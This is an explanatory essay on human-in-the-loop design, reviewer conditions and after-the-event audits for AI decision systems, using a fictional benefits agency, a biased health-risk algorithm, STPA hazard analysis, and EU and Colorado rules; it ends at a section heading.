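# Human-in-the-loop design and after-the-event audit as ways of overseeing AI systems

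## What the checks are and when each one acts

Human-in-the-loop design gives people a part in making or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In an after-the-event audit, someone examines the system once it has been in use, usually against a written standard. Both come up most often where software makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or whose brain scan a doctor reads first.

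Human-in-the-loop design and after-the-event audit belong to a longer list of checks. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes human judgment entering during design, in real time, or in audits of decisions already made. Organisations also have to decide whether to release a system at all, and many keep measuring it after release. Together, these make five checks, which are design-stage involvement, pre-deployment sign-off, review of individual decisions, post-deployment monitoring, and audit with enforcement.

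### An example: the benefits agency

Take a benefits agency that uses an AI system to decide applications. The agency is fictional, and so are all its figures. The system handles 100,000 applications a year. It approves 70,000 and refuses 30,000, and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong refusals, meaning that the applicant was eligible and the system turned them down anyway. One refusal in 15 is therefore a mistake. Over 250 working days the agency sends out 120 refusals a day, about eight of them wrong, and the eight letters look like the other 112. (Ineligible people whom the system approves are a separate kind of error, and these starting figures leave them out.)

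According to the EDPS briefing, such a system should stop and refer an application to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared or hardship is undocumented.

Suppose the agency bought its system from a software firm. In the terms of EU law, the firm is the provider, which makes the system, and the agency is the deployer, which uses it on its own cases. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of part of the EU's AI Act, an organisation also counts as a provider if it has a system developed for it and puts that system into service under its own name. An agency that commissioned its own software could therefore be both provider and deployer. The distinction matters because the deployer, which alone handles the applications, often cannot change the model, while the provider usually can.

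### The five checks in order

Design-stage involvement happens before anyone builds or buys the system. Caseworkers, benefits lawyers or claimants help decide what it is for and how it should work. They might point out that three months of payslips are a poor guide to the income of someone who works only in summer.

Pre-deployment sign-off is the decision that a system may go into use. At the agency, the director might make it after seeing how the system performed on old applications whose correct outcome the staff already knew. The AI Act has its own procedure for systems it classes as high-risk, the conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

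Once the system is running, review of individual decisions lets a caseworker check a proposed refusal and change it before the letter goes out. Post-deployment monitoring tracks aggregate figures, such as the share of applications refused each month or the share of appeals that succeed. The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the provider's part of this work, which is to collect experience from a system's use to spot any need for immediate correction.

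An auditor periodically examines the system or the agency against a stated standard and writes a report. For example, the auditor might sample several hundred of last year's refusals and decide each one again. Enforcement is the action an authority can take on the findings, up to a recall, which under the AI Act includes disabling a system that deployers already have.

| Check | When it acts | Who performs it | What it examines |
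|---|---|---|---|
| Design-stage involvement | Before anyone builds or buys the system | Insiders, with invited experts and affected people | The plan for a system |
| Pre-deployment sign-off | Before first use | A manager, a hired certifier or a regulator | A finished system |
| Review of individual decisions | At each decision, before it takes effect | Insiders, usually the deployer's staff | One decision |
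| Post-deployment monitoring | Continuously during use | Mostly insiders at the provider or deployer | A system |
| Audit with enforcement | At intervals, or after an incident | An internal audit team, a hired outsider or a regulator | A system or an organisation |

The column on who performs each check is the least precise. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) divides audits into internal ones, which an organisation's own audit team carries out, and external ones. The external auditors it lists include audit firms, standards bodies, researchers and civil society groups. A newspaper or university that tests the agency's system uninvited is outside the agency, but the agency hasn't hired it and it has none of a regulator's powers.

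Audits also differ in what they examine. *Audit Cards* (2025) borrows a distinction between model audits, governance audits and application audits. At the benefits agency, a model audit would test the software itself. A governance audit would examine how the provider or the agency is run, including who can stop the system and who reads the complaints. An application audit would look at the software as the agency uses it, on its own claimants.

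### Before and after the harm

Lawyers and economists use *ex ante* for what comes before an event and *ex post* for what comes after it. For checks on AI, the useful event is the harm. At the agency, that is when a wrong refusal takes effect and an eligible person goes without the money. Design-stage involvement, sign-off and review of the individual decision all come before the harm, and an audit of last year's refusals comes after it. Monitoring acts both before and after harm, since it detects wrong refusals that have already gone out and can lead to a change that prevents more. Economists have a theory of when it is better to act before harm and when after, which bears on how to combine these checks.

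Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying a check by whether the person can still step in before the output takes effect, which is a better guide than elapsed time. If the agency holds each day's refusals overnight and a caseworker goes through the batch in the morning, the review is ex ante, however slow it is. If the refusal letters go out at once and someone reads the log an hour later, the review is ex post for everyone in that log.

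Other writers choose a different reference point. The EDPS briefing uses "ex ante" for oversight before deployment and treats real-time supervision as a separate stage. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also has three periods (ex ante, real-time and ex post), but it uses "control" for operational checks before or during use, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for checks after the event. Many other authors would also use "oversight" for a doctor correcting a machine's report on the spot. Anyone comparing two documents on "human oversight" should check which period each one covers.

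Timing also matters because of drift, a change in a system's performance after release that can start in the inputs, the users or the system itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how data can shift over time, people can adjust their behaviour to a system's outputs, and unplanned uses can appear. At the agency, a local factory might close, leading to many applications from people with redundancy pay, which the system has rarely processed. Claimants' advisers might learn which phrases on the form lead to refusal and stop using them. The provider might also release an update. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In all these cases, the system the director signed off behaved differently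 from the one now deciding applications.

### Two phrases with more than one meaning

"Human in the loop" is the most confusing term. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists use it for two quite different roles. One is an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain. The other is a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The manager has a particular candidate to consider, whereas the annotator influences many later decisions without seeing any of them.

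Design researchers use the phrase more broadly. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, apply it to methods that let experts guide a system's requirements, prompts and evaluation. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The university's teaching consultants supplied model conversations, helped write the scoring criteria and reviewed sample answers. Because the chatbot was meant to reply to lecturers in real time, the consultants had to influence it through that earlier work. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, use the phrase for human roles across a system's whole life, from formulating the problem to maintenance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence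 (HCAI)* (2026) also extends the loop to governance.

Accounts of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI show some of this confusion. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the expert group's guidelines as defining human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, summarised the same group's definition as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which is a much larger job. Both firms report that the group classed involvement in the design cycle as human-*on*-the-loop.

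Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest asking anyone who uses the phrase "human in the loop" whether it refers to training or to decisions in use. They would rather drop the metaphor altogether for decision systems. It comes from the remote control of machines, where sensors send signals to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. A benefits decision goes out to the applicant and has no such return path. They are right about the metaphor, but the phrase is now too common to avoid, so the practical remedy is to use it with only one meaning. A human in the loop is a person who reviews an individual output and can change it before it takes effect. The teaching consultants' work was design-stage involvement instead.

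A human on the loop watches a system run and can step in, but doesn't approve each output. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If an agency's refusal letters can't go out until a caseworker confirms them, the caseworker is a gate, even if confirming has become a reflex. If the letters go out at six o'clock unless somebody stops them, that person is a switch. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because only a gate holds back the output until a human acts. An older ten-step scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only slightly in degree.

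"Audit" is also ambiguous about timing. In ordinary usage an audit looks back, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites earlier research that treats audits as evaluations throughout a system's development and use. That paper calls its own proposal "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes internal audits of products that a company is still considering for release, and says that external audits can also take place before deployment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* is closer to ordinary usage, with "evaluation" before deployment and "auditing" after.

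The simplest way to tell these checks apart is by when they happen. An examination before first use provides evidence for the sign-off, whatever it is called, while an audit proper examines a system already in use. Even a check on a system in use may not qualify as an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI as part of larger systems, says an audit needs an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the whole system and its risks. Most of the audits it collected had no independent external auditor, and the review concludes that as a group they look more like evaluations.

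### Three layers of oversight for a running system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to sort the checks on systems already in use. It separates the task from the oversight of the task, then divides the oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. One of its worked examples is a hospital tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score, and a radiologist interprets the scan and signs the report.

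The real-time layer is that radiologist, working on one patient. If the tool misses a bleed, or mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for one, the radiologist can override it before anyone treats the patient based on its result. Gaube and colleagues list time pressure and automation bias among the risks at this layer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong.

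In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look for patterns across many scans. They meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident or a software update. They look for signs such as a sudden rise in the tool's alerts or a cluster of cases in which radiologists overruled it. Because they review many scans, they can also notice that the tool does worse on one group of patients, which no single scan would show. They can have the model retrained, change the order in which staff read scans, or suspend the tool while they investigate.

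In the compliance layer, regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies check the tool and its use against the law, the contract and the tool's approved purpose. They can order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification. Gaube and colleagues' general definition says this layer monitors in real time, but in their head-scan example it conducts scheduled audits and responds to serious incidents, which is closer to what regulators do.

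Overseers in all three layers follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several, and the radiologist who uses the tool is also its real-time overseer. The layers correspond fairly well to the checks that act after release. Real-time oversight is review of individual decisions, systemic oversight is monitoring, and compliance oversight is audit with enforcement. The framework has no layer for design-stage involvement or sign-off because it starts from a system already in use.

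Gaube and colleagues also describe information passing between layers, and the benefits agency would depend on that. A caseworker may notice that the system keeps refusing people who have two part-time jobs. She can correct the refusals in her own cases, but to get those in other caseworkers' cases corrected, she has to tell the team that monitors the totals. If the fault is in the model, that team has to report it to the provider.

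## Involving experts while a system is designed

If a caseworker notices that a system already in use keeps refusing people with two part-time jobs, the provider has to change the model and the agency has to trace everyone it wrongly refused. Somebody could have removed that fault before the agency signed the contract. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives the usual engineering reason for starting early, which is that dealing with safety at the outset avoids expensive changes late in development. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, analysed the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is a judgement in hindsight.

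### Six decisions that are cheap to change early

The earliest decision is whether to automate at all. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, call this the most effective point to limit harm. They wrote their guidance on AI in public benefits for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates fighting technology-driven benefit cuts. Some benefit rules require judgement, such as whether a person "needs" a service or "intended" to deceive. Caseworkers and benefits lawyers know which rules those are, while an engineer may see only the wording. Mistakes here can be expensive. Michigan's faulty system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud has cost the state $75 million in liability. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that if ethnic origin,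 say, influences nearly every piece of data, an algorithm will only hide the institution's need for fundamental change.

Next comes what the system predicts. The agency's engineers would probably train it on past decisions, because those are in the database. A model trained that way predicts what caseworkers used to decide, including their mistakes. Staff who handle appeals know where the mistakes cluster. They might propose using each decision as it stood after appeal, or having benefits lawyers decide a sample afresh. (The first option still misses people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.)

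Designers also choose which data stand in for the facts they care about, such as three months of payslips for a seasonal worker's income. Claimants can help with this choice in a way that staff can't. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that if a system matches records across several databases, the claimant is the one who knows that a record belongs to somebody else.

Someone has to decide which errors are worse. Suppose the provider can loosen the approval threshold so that the agency makes 500 fewer wrong refusals a year but approves 1,500 more ineligible people. The looser setting is better only if one wrong refusal does more than three times as much harm as one wrong approval. An engineer can estimate these numbers but has no special knowledge of the harm. A debt adviser knows what happens to a family that misses a month's money, and that a wrong approval can also hurt the claimant,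 who may have to pay it all back a year later.

The design should settle who can stop the system and what happens to applications when they do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to switch efficiently to a human-only process. Operations managers know whether that is realistic. The agency receives 400 applications each working day, so if a caseworker can decide ten a day from scratch, it needs 40 caseworkers to keep up without the system. If it has let them go, it can't really stop the system. A procurement lawyer should also check that the contract lets the agency switch the system off without the provider's consent.

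The last design decision is what the system should record. An auditor can reassess an old refusal only if the agency has kept the information the system used at the time. Auditors and appeal lawyers know what these records need to contain, and keeping them from the first day is much easier than reconstructing them later.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A poor choice of prediction target can go unnoticed for a long time. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. This seemed to work well by some measures of accuracy. But because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients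 than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those receiving extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that, without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help. The findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but by industry estimates, similar tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

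Outside researchers found the error only after deployment. They needed unusual access to find it, because most such algorithms are proprietary and the study required two kinds of record for the same patients. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that insurance claims generated the risk scores, while medical records showed how sick each patient was. The researchers then reported their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer built a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

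Clinicians on the design team might have caught the problem, since they had some of the relevant knowledge. Black patients in the study tended to spend more on care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes, and hospital doctors see those patients arrive. But doctors were already involved in using the scores. Chicago Booth describes a programme that took patients from the 97th percentile upwards automatically and asked for a doctor's input on those between the 55th and the 96th. A doctor considering one patient at a time could hardly have seen a pattern that shows up only across thousands of patients.

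*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* attributes the lower use of care among insured Black patients to obstacles to access, or to distrust rooted in abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, in which doctors deliberately left Black patients untreated. Patients and researchers who study access to care may know more about these causes than a specialist does. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either, because the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

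A clinician asked to approve the finished score would therefore probably have missed the error. They would have had a fair chance of catching it if the design team had asked them, before anyone settled on cost as the target, to describe patients who are very ill but cost little. The team could then have checked the answer with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. The method could identify the least biased target even in a sample that small.

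### A hazard analysis for the benefits agency

Safety engineers have procedures for working out what could go wrong with a system before a team builds it. An older one, failure mode and effects analysis, looks at how individual components could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains in four steps, starts from the harm to be prevented. It also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. In one of the handbook's examples, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator because the software left out the small dip an aircraft makes as it comes to a stop. Without that cue, they pressed harder and longer than they needed to.

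**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system list the losses they find unacceptable. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Each hazard names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it could cause. For the agency, the lists might begin like this:

- L-1: An eligible person goes without money for food or rent.
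- L-2: Public money goes to people with no right to it.
- L-3: A claimant's private information gets out.
- H-1: The agency refuses an eligible applicant [L-1].
- H-2: The agency keeps an eligible applicant waiting past the deadline [L-1].
- H-3: The agency approves an ineligible applicant [L-2].
- H-4: The agency shows a claimant's file to someone with no right to see it [L-3].

"The model misreads a payslip" does not belong on the list. It is one possible cause of H-1, and naming causes this early makes it easier to overlook others.

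A hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the agency must not refuse eligible applicants". A further constraint covers what happens if the hazard occurs anyway: the agency must find the mistake and pay before the applicant misses the rent. These constraints don't mention a caseworker or an audit. Leveson and Thomas leave solutions out at this stage because settling on one can hide a better one. Designers then have to weigh human review of refusals against other ideas, such as telephoning applicants about missing documents.

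In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and information running back up. The director is above the caseworkers, who are above the system, and the provider's engineers control the model. Drawing the diagram can expose a gap. At the agency, for example, the appeals office might know which refusals were wrong, while the engineers who could correct the model never hear about them.

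Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and found that missing feedback between teams was a common problem. They also found that a system's place in the diagram can change. One of their cases, an algorithm that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, is nominally an aid, but if a hospital requires doctors to use it, it in effect controls them. Similarly, if the agency's caseworkers need a manager's permission to overrule a refusal, an accurate diagram would place the system above the caseworkers.

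The diagram also helps designers decide what to log. For each responsibility, Leveson and Thomas ask what the person must know to carry it out, and then what information would tell them. For the agency, that might give the following:

| Responsibility | What the person must know | What the system should record |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker corrects a wrong refusal before the letter goes out | Whether the evidence supports the refusal | The applicant's documents, the figures the system took from them and its reason for refusing |
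| The monitoring team notices a rise in wrong refusals | How often caseworkers or appeals reverse a refusal, and for whom | Each reversal, with its date, reason and case number |
| The director suspends the system | Whether errors have passed the level the director accepted | Regular error estimates, by version of the model |
| An auditor decides old refusals again | What the system had to go on that day | A preserved copy of the inputs, the rules and the model version |

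In **step 3**, the analysts identify unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The first three examples concern the system's referral of an application to a caseworker, and the last concerns the director's power to suspend the system.

| How the action goes wrong | Example at the agency | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The system does not refer an application whose income records conflict | H-1 |
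| It happens when it shouldn't | The system refers every self-employed applicant, and a backlog builds up | H-2 |
| It happens too early, too late or out of order | The system refers an application after the refusal letter has gone out | H-1 |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The director lifts a suspension before the provider has fixed the fault | H-1 |

In the fourth and last step, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which are the reasons each unsafe action might happen. The system might fail to refer conflicting records because it reads only the most recent payslip, or because someone raised the referral threshold to clear a backlog. The analysts turn each explanation into a requirement for the design or a test for the finished system.

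Rismani and colleagues recommend adapting hazard analysis to AI by including social losses, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. They also analyse how people collect data, build the model and use it, because developers control those activities better than they control what a model learns. Applying the same steps to the health algorithm would have identified a hazard such as "the programme passes over a sicker patient for a healthier one". Somebody would then have had to explain why a cost score could not cause it, and the quality of that explanation would have depended on who took part.

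### Who took part in two design exercises, and what changed

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people design the screen they would use to oversee an AI that grades student tests. The twelve participants, all of whom had graded before, worked in two groups of three computer science students and two groups of three psychology researchers. They first had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything and concluded this was hopeless.

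In a second session, the groups made paper mock-ups. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task, because deciding on every test drew them back into grading. One of those groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for instance to bring up students who had only just failed. The participants changed the design only on paper, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new screens help anyone find more errors.

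Some of the requests might even do harm. One group wanted a chatbot with a human name and face, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features can lead to bias and over-reliance, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies not to describe AI in human terms at all. Users know what frustrates them about a task, but a screen they enjoy may still make them worse at it. Nor would every good idea transfer to the benefits agency. If caseworkers had only a "finish" button, refusals that nobody had opened would go out with the rest. (What a reviewer needs in order to do the job well is a subject of its own.)

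The workshop behind *Rethinking the Loop* included advocates, government officials, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits, and it produced a set of recommendations. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban do not say how many people attended or who proposed each recommendation, and they report no change to a working system.

Neither exercise compares a system that experts helped to design with one built without them, and Rismani and colleagues don't either. The repair of the health algorithm comes closest, because it changed the target and measured the difference. It shows how much a better design decision can improve a system, but not how often consulting experts leads to one. The agency could run its own comparison before it buys. It would train one version on the engineers' first choice of target and another on the target that the appeals staff prefer. It would then have benefits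 lawyers decide several hundred old applications afresh, and use those decisions to count each version's wrong refusals.

### Where involvement fails

Experts are often brought in too late. US agencies sometimes have to invite public comment on a new rule, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban observe that by then the agency has finalised its plans and is unlikely to change much. They doubt that a standard 30-day comment period is enough for a system that took years to develop. They want agencies to start consulting when they first discuss the problem, and to consult again before choosing a vendor. Engineers can begin analysing a system at that early stage, before there is a design to examine, because STPA needs only a rough diagram with one controller, one command and one controlled process to start. Analysing a finished design is still worthwhile, but the findings cost more to act on.

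Experts may also have no power to refuse a system. The caseworkers who use it every day usually have little say in whether the agency buys it, and claimants have less. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose giving claimants, or a body they can join, formal powers, ideally to approve or reject a use of AI and at the least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. A veto is hard to reconcile with an agency's legal responsibility for its decisions. A right to information is easier to grant, and would be stronger if the agency also had to publish its reasons whenever it overruled the claimants or that body.

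A harder problem is that experts can share the builders' assumptions. Experienced graders in the workshops slipped back into grading because that was how they had always worked, and a hospital's own managers might have found cost a natural measure of need. Adding more people from the same profession does little to fix this. Kusner and Loftus recommend developing algorithms with the people they are likely to affect and suggest a rotating panel from several disciplines. This takes money, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to pay participants and cover their childcare and travel, without counting the payment against their eligibility for benefits. They also want agencies to provide technical support, because a claimant who can't follow the documents will tend to defer to whoever wrote them.

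Even a good panel will fail to foresee some harms. Rismani and colleagues found a class of scenarios where retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards that designers put in place. They propose repeating the analysis as the system changes. Designers can also make unforeseen harms easier to find. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend recording when, why and for whom staff overrule the system, and having senior staff investigate if the rate of overrides suddenly drops. At the agency, a drop might mean that the model has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking, and the recorded reasons and appeal results would help senior staff tell which.

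## Setting up a person to review the system's decisions

How the agency sets up caseworkers' jobs largely determines whether they keep checking the system's decisions. The agency has to choose which refusals they see and when, what evidence and how much time they get, and what they may change. It also has to test the arrangement, because reviewers can introduce mistakes as well as correct them.

### Four conditions for effective review

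In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They conclude that a person can reliably reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much a reviewer needs depends on the setting.

Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. A caseworker who can cancel a refusal before the letter goes out has this power, but someone whose stop button is broken or whose objections the organisation ignores by default does not. The agency should therefore check what happens after an override, especially if a manager has to approve it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and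 the crash. This result is about what people felt, but a caseworker who feels the same way has little reason to read a file closely.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. The caseworker needs to see the applicant's file and the reason for the refusal, and to know the system's usual weaknesses. The order in which she sees the evidence also matters. Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output can act as an anchor, drawing attention to evidence that fits it. The agency could show her the documents and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the refusal. This takes time, though. A caseworker who decides ten applications a day from scratch spends about 45 minutes on each, so a ten-minute review can't be a complete second decision.

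Sterz and colleagues describe self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes sustained attention. Their example is watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading 120 refusals a day, 112 of them correct, might be almost as dull. A reliable system makes attention harder to sustain, because it is rational to focus where things go wrong more often, and a long run without trouble can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The agency could limit how long anyone reviews in a day and mix the work with ordinary casework. It could also train reviewers on the system's real past errors, since practice with errors can help people recognise them later.

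A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk. Some jobs conflict with that aim, as when a personnel manager has to invite the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. At the agency, a target for clearing the backlog might create such a conflict. Asking people to justify their decisions tends to make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that this can backfire if only overrides require a report. A caseworker who suspects a mistake but can't quite explain it may then let the refusal stand. The agency should ask for a short reason whether or not the caseworker overrides the system. Good job design also helps. Faas and colleagues suggest that people who find oversight motivating and satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

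According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three of these conditions is morally responsible for how well they reduce the risk. The list can therefore also be used to identify unfair blame. Gaube and colleagues are especially worried about organisations that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. If the agency gives one caseworker an hour to sign all 120 refusals, on this account she is not responsible for most of the mistakes, even though her name is on all of them.

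### What EU and Colorado law ask of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, though this duty does not apply yet. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compared this list, in the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, with their own conditions. Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

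The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by a person whom the deployer designates and who meets several requirements. They match the four conditions fairly well:

| Condition | Article 14(4) of the AI Act | Colorado's statute |
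|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely | Has authority to approve, modify or override the decision |
| Epistemic access | Understands the system's capacities and limits, watches for anomalies and interprets outputs correctly | Has training, considers the available primary evidence, and knows the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and principal factors |
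| Self-control | Remains aware of automation bias | Does not default to the system's output |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

Colorado's wording is stronger in two places. A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, but a reviewer who defaults to the output fails Colorado's definition, though that is hard to prove from a single decision. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14(4) for leaving out the system's inputs. At the agency, a caseworker would notice from the inputs that the payslips came from the wrong three months.

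But Colorado's right to a review is narrower. A person can request one only after an adverse outcome, and the deployer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although litigation involving the AI company xAI could affect enforcement. The law might not help the agency's applicants. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), a law-firm briefing, the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services.

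Much of the practical detail is in draft rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Upper management would not be allowed to steer the reviewer, and the deployer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These provisions come closest to ensuring that the reviewer has fitting intentions. The deployer would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and would have to pause the adverse outcome where possible. A pause would help someone whose existing benefit is about to stop, but a new applicant would still go without the benefit during the review.

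The August draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Mondaq reports that a 6 October revision, which was not final either, would allow tools that only summarise, translate or organise information, and would allow outside reviewers if their contract protects individual decisions from the deployer's influence.

In one of the August draft's examples, a tenant loses a lease partly because of past rental violations, but has evidence that investigations cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would not help, because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence. In another example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This second kind of review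 would be a poor model for the agency, whose software could work exactly as designed and still refuse a seasonal worker because of a fault in the design.

The Colorado Department of Law also proposed treating a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. But reversals can be wrong, and most reversals may be wrong when the system rarely makes mistakes.

### Why rare mistakes are hard to correct

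Suppose the agency holds back every refusal until a caseworker has spent ten minutes on it. Reviewing 30,000 refusals takes 5,000 hours a year, or 20 hours every working day, which is about three full-time jobs. Suppose also that the reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. (These rates are invented, like the agency's other figures. Experiments give a range of results for real reviewers.)

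The reviewers fix 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong refusals and leave 800. They also overturn 1,400 of the 28,000 correct refusals, which gives benefits to ineligible people. More than half of their 2,600 reversals are therefore mistakes, and the review raises the number of these applicants with the wrong outcome from 2,000 to 2,200.

The reviewers leave 95% of the correct refusals alone, but there are 14 correct refusals for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals produces many of them. For the review to reduce the total number of wrong outcomes, reviewers must be more than 14 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one, and these reviewers are only 12 times as likely. In general, if a share *p* of the refusals under review are wrong, this ratio must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*.

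A better system is therefore harder to review usefully. If the provider halved the wrong refusals to 1,000, the required ratio would rise to 29. The same reviewers would then fix 600 wrong refusals and overturn 1,450 correct ones.

Counting every mistake equally may be unfair to the reviewers. Their work corrects 1,200 wrong refusals but adds 1,400 wrong approvals, which does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a wrong approval. Many people would think it is. The agency also has to decide whether a correction is worth a little over four hours of a caseworker's time.

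A second caseworker could check each reversal to prevent bad ones, which would take another 433 hours. If the second caseworker had the same rates as the first and judged independently, the check would reduce bad reversals from 1,400 to 70. It would also reduce good reversals from 1,200 to 720, so 480 eligible people would be refused again. The real gains would probably be smaller, because a misleading file can mislead both caseworkers in the same way.

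Reviewing refusals also doesn't catch ineligible people whom the system approved. The reviewers never see those files, and a person who wrongly receives money is unlikely to appeal. Checking all 70,000 approvals at the same pace would take nearly 11,700 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would take 167 hours and would at least show how common wrong approvals are.

### Choosing which refusals to review, and when

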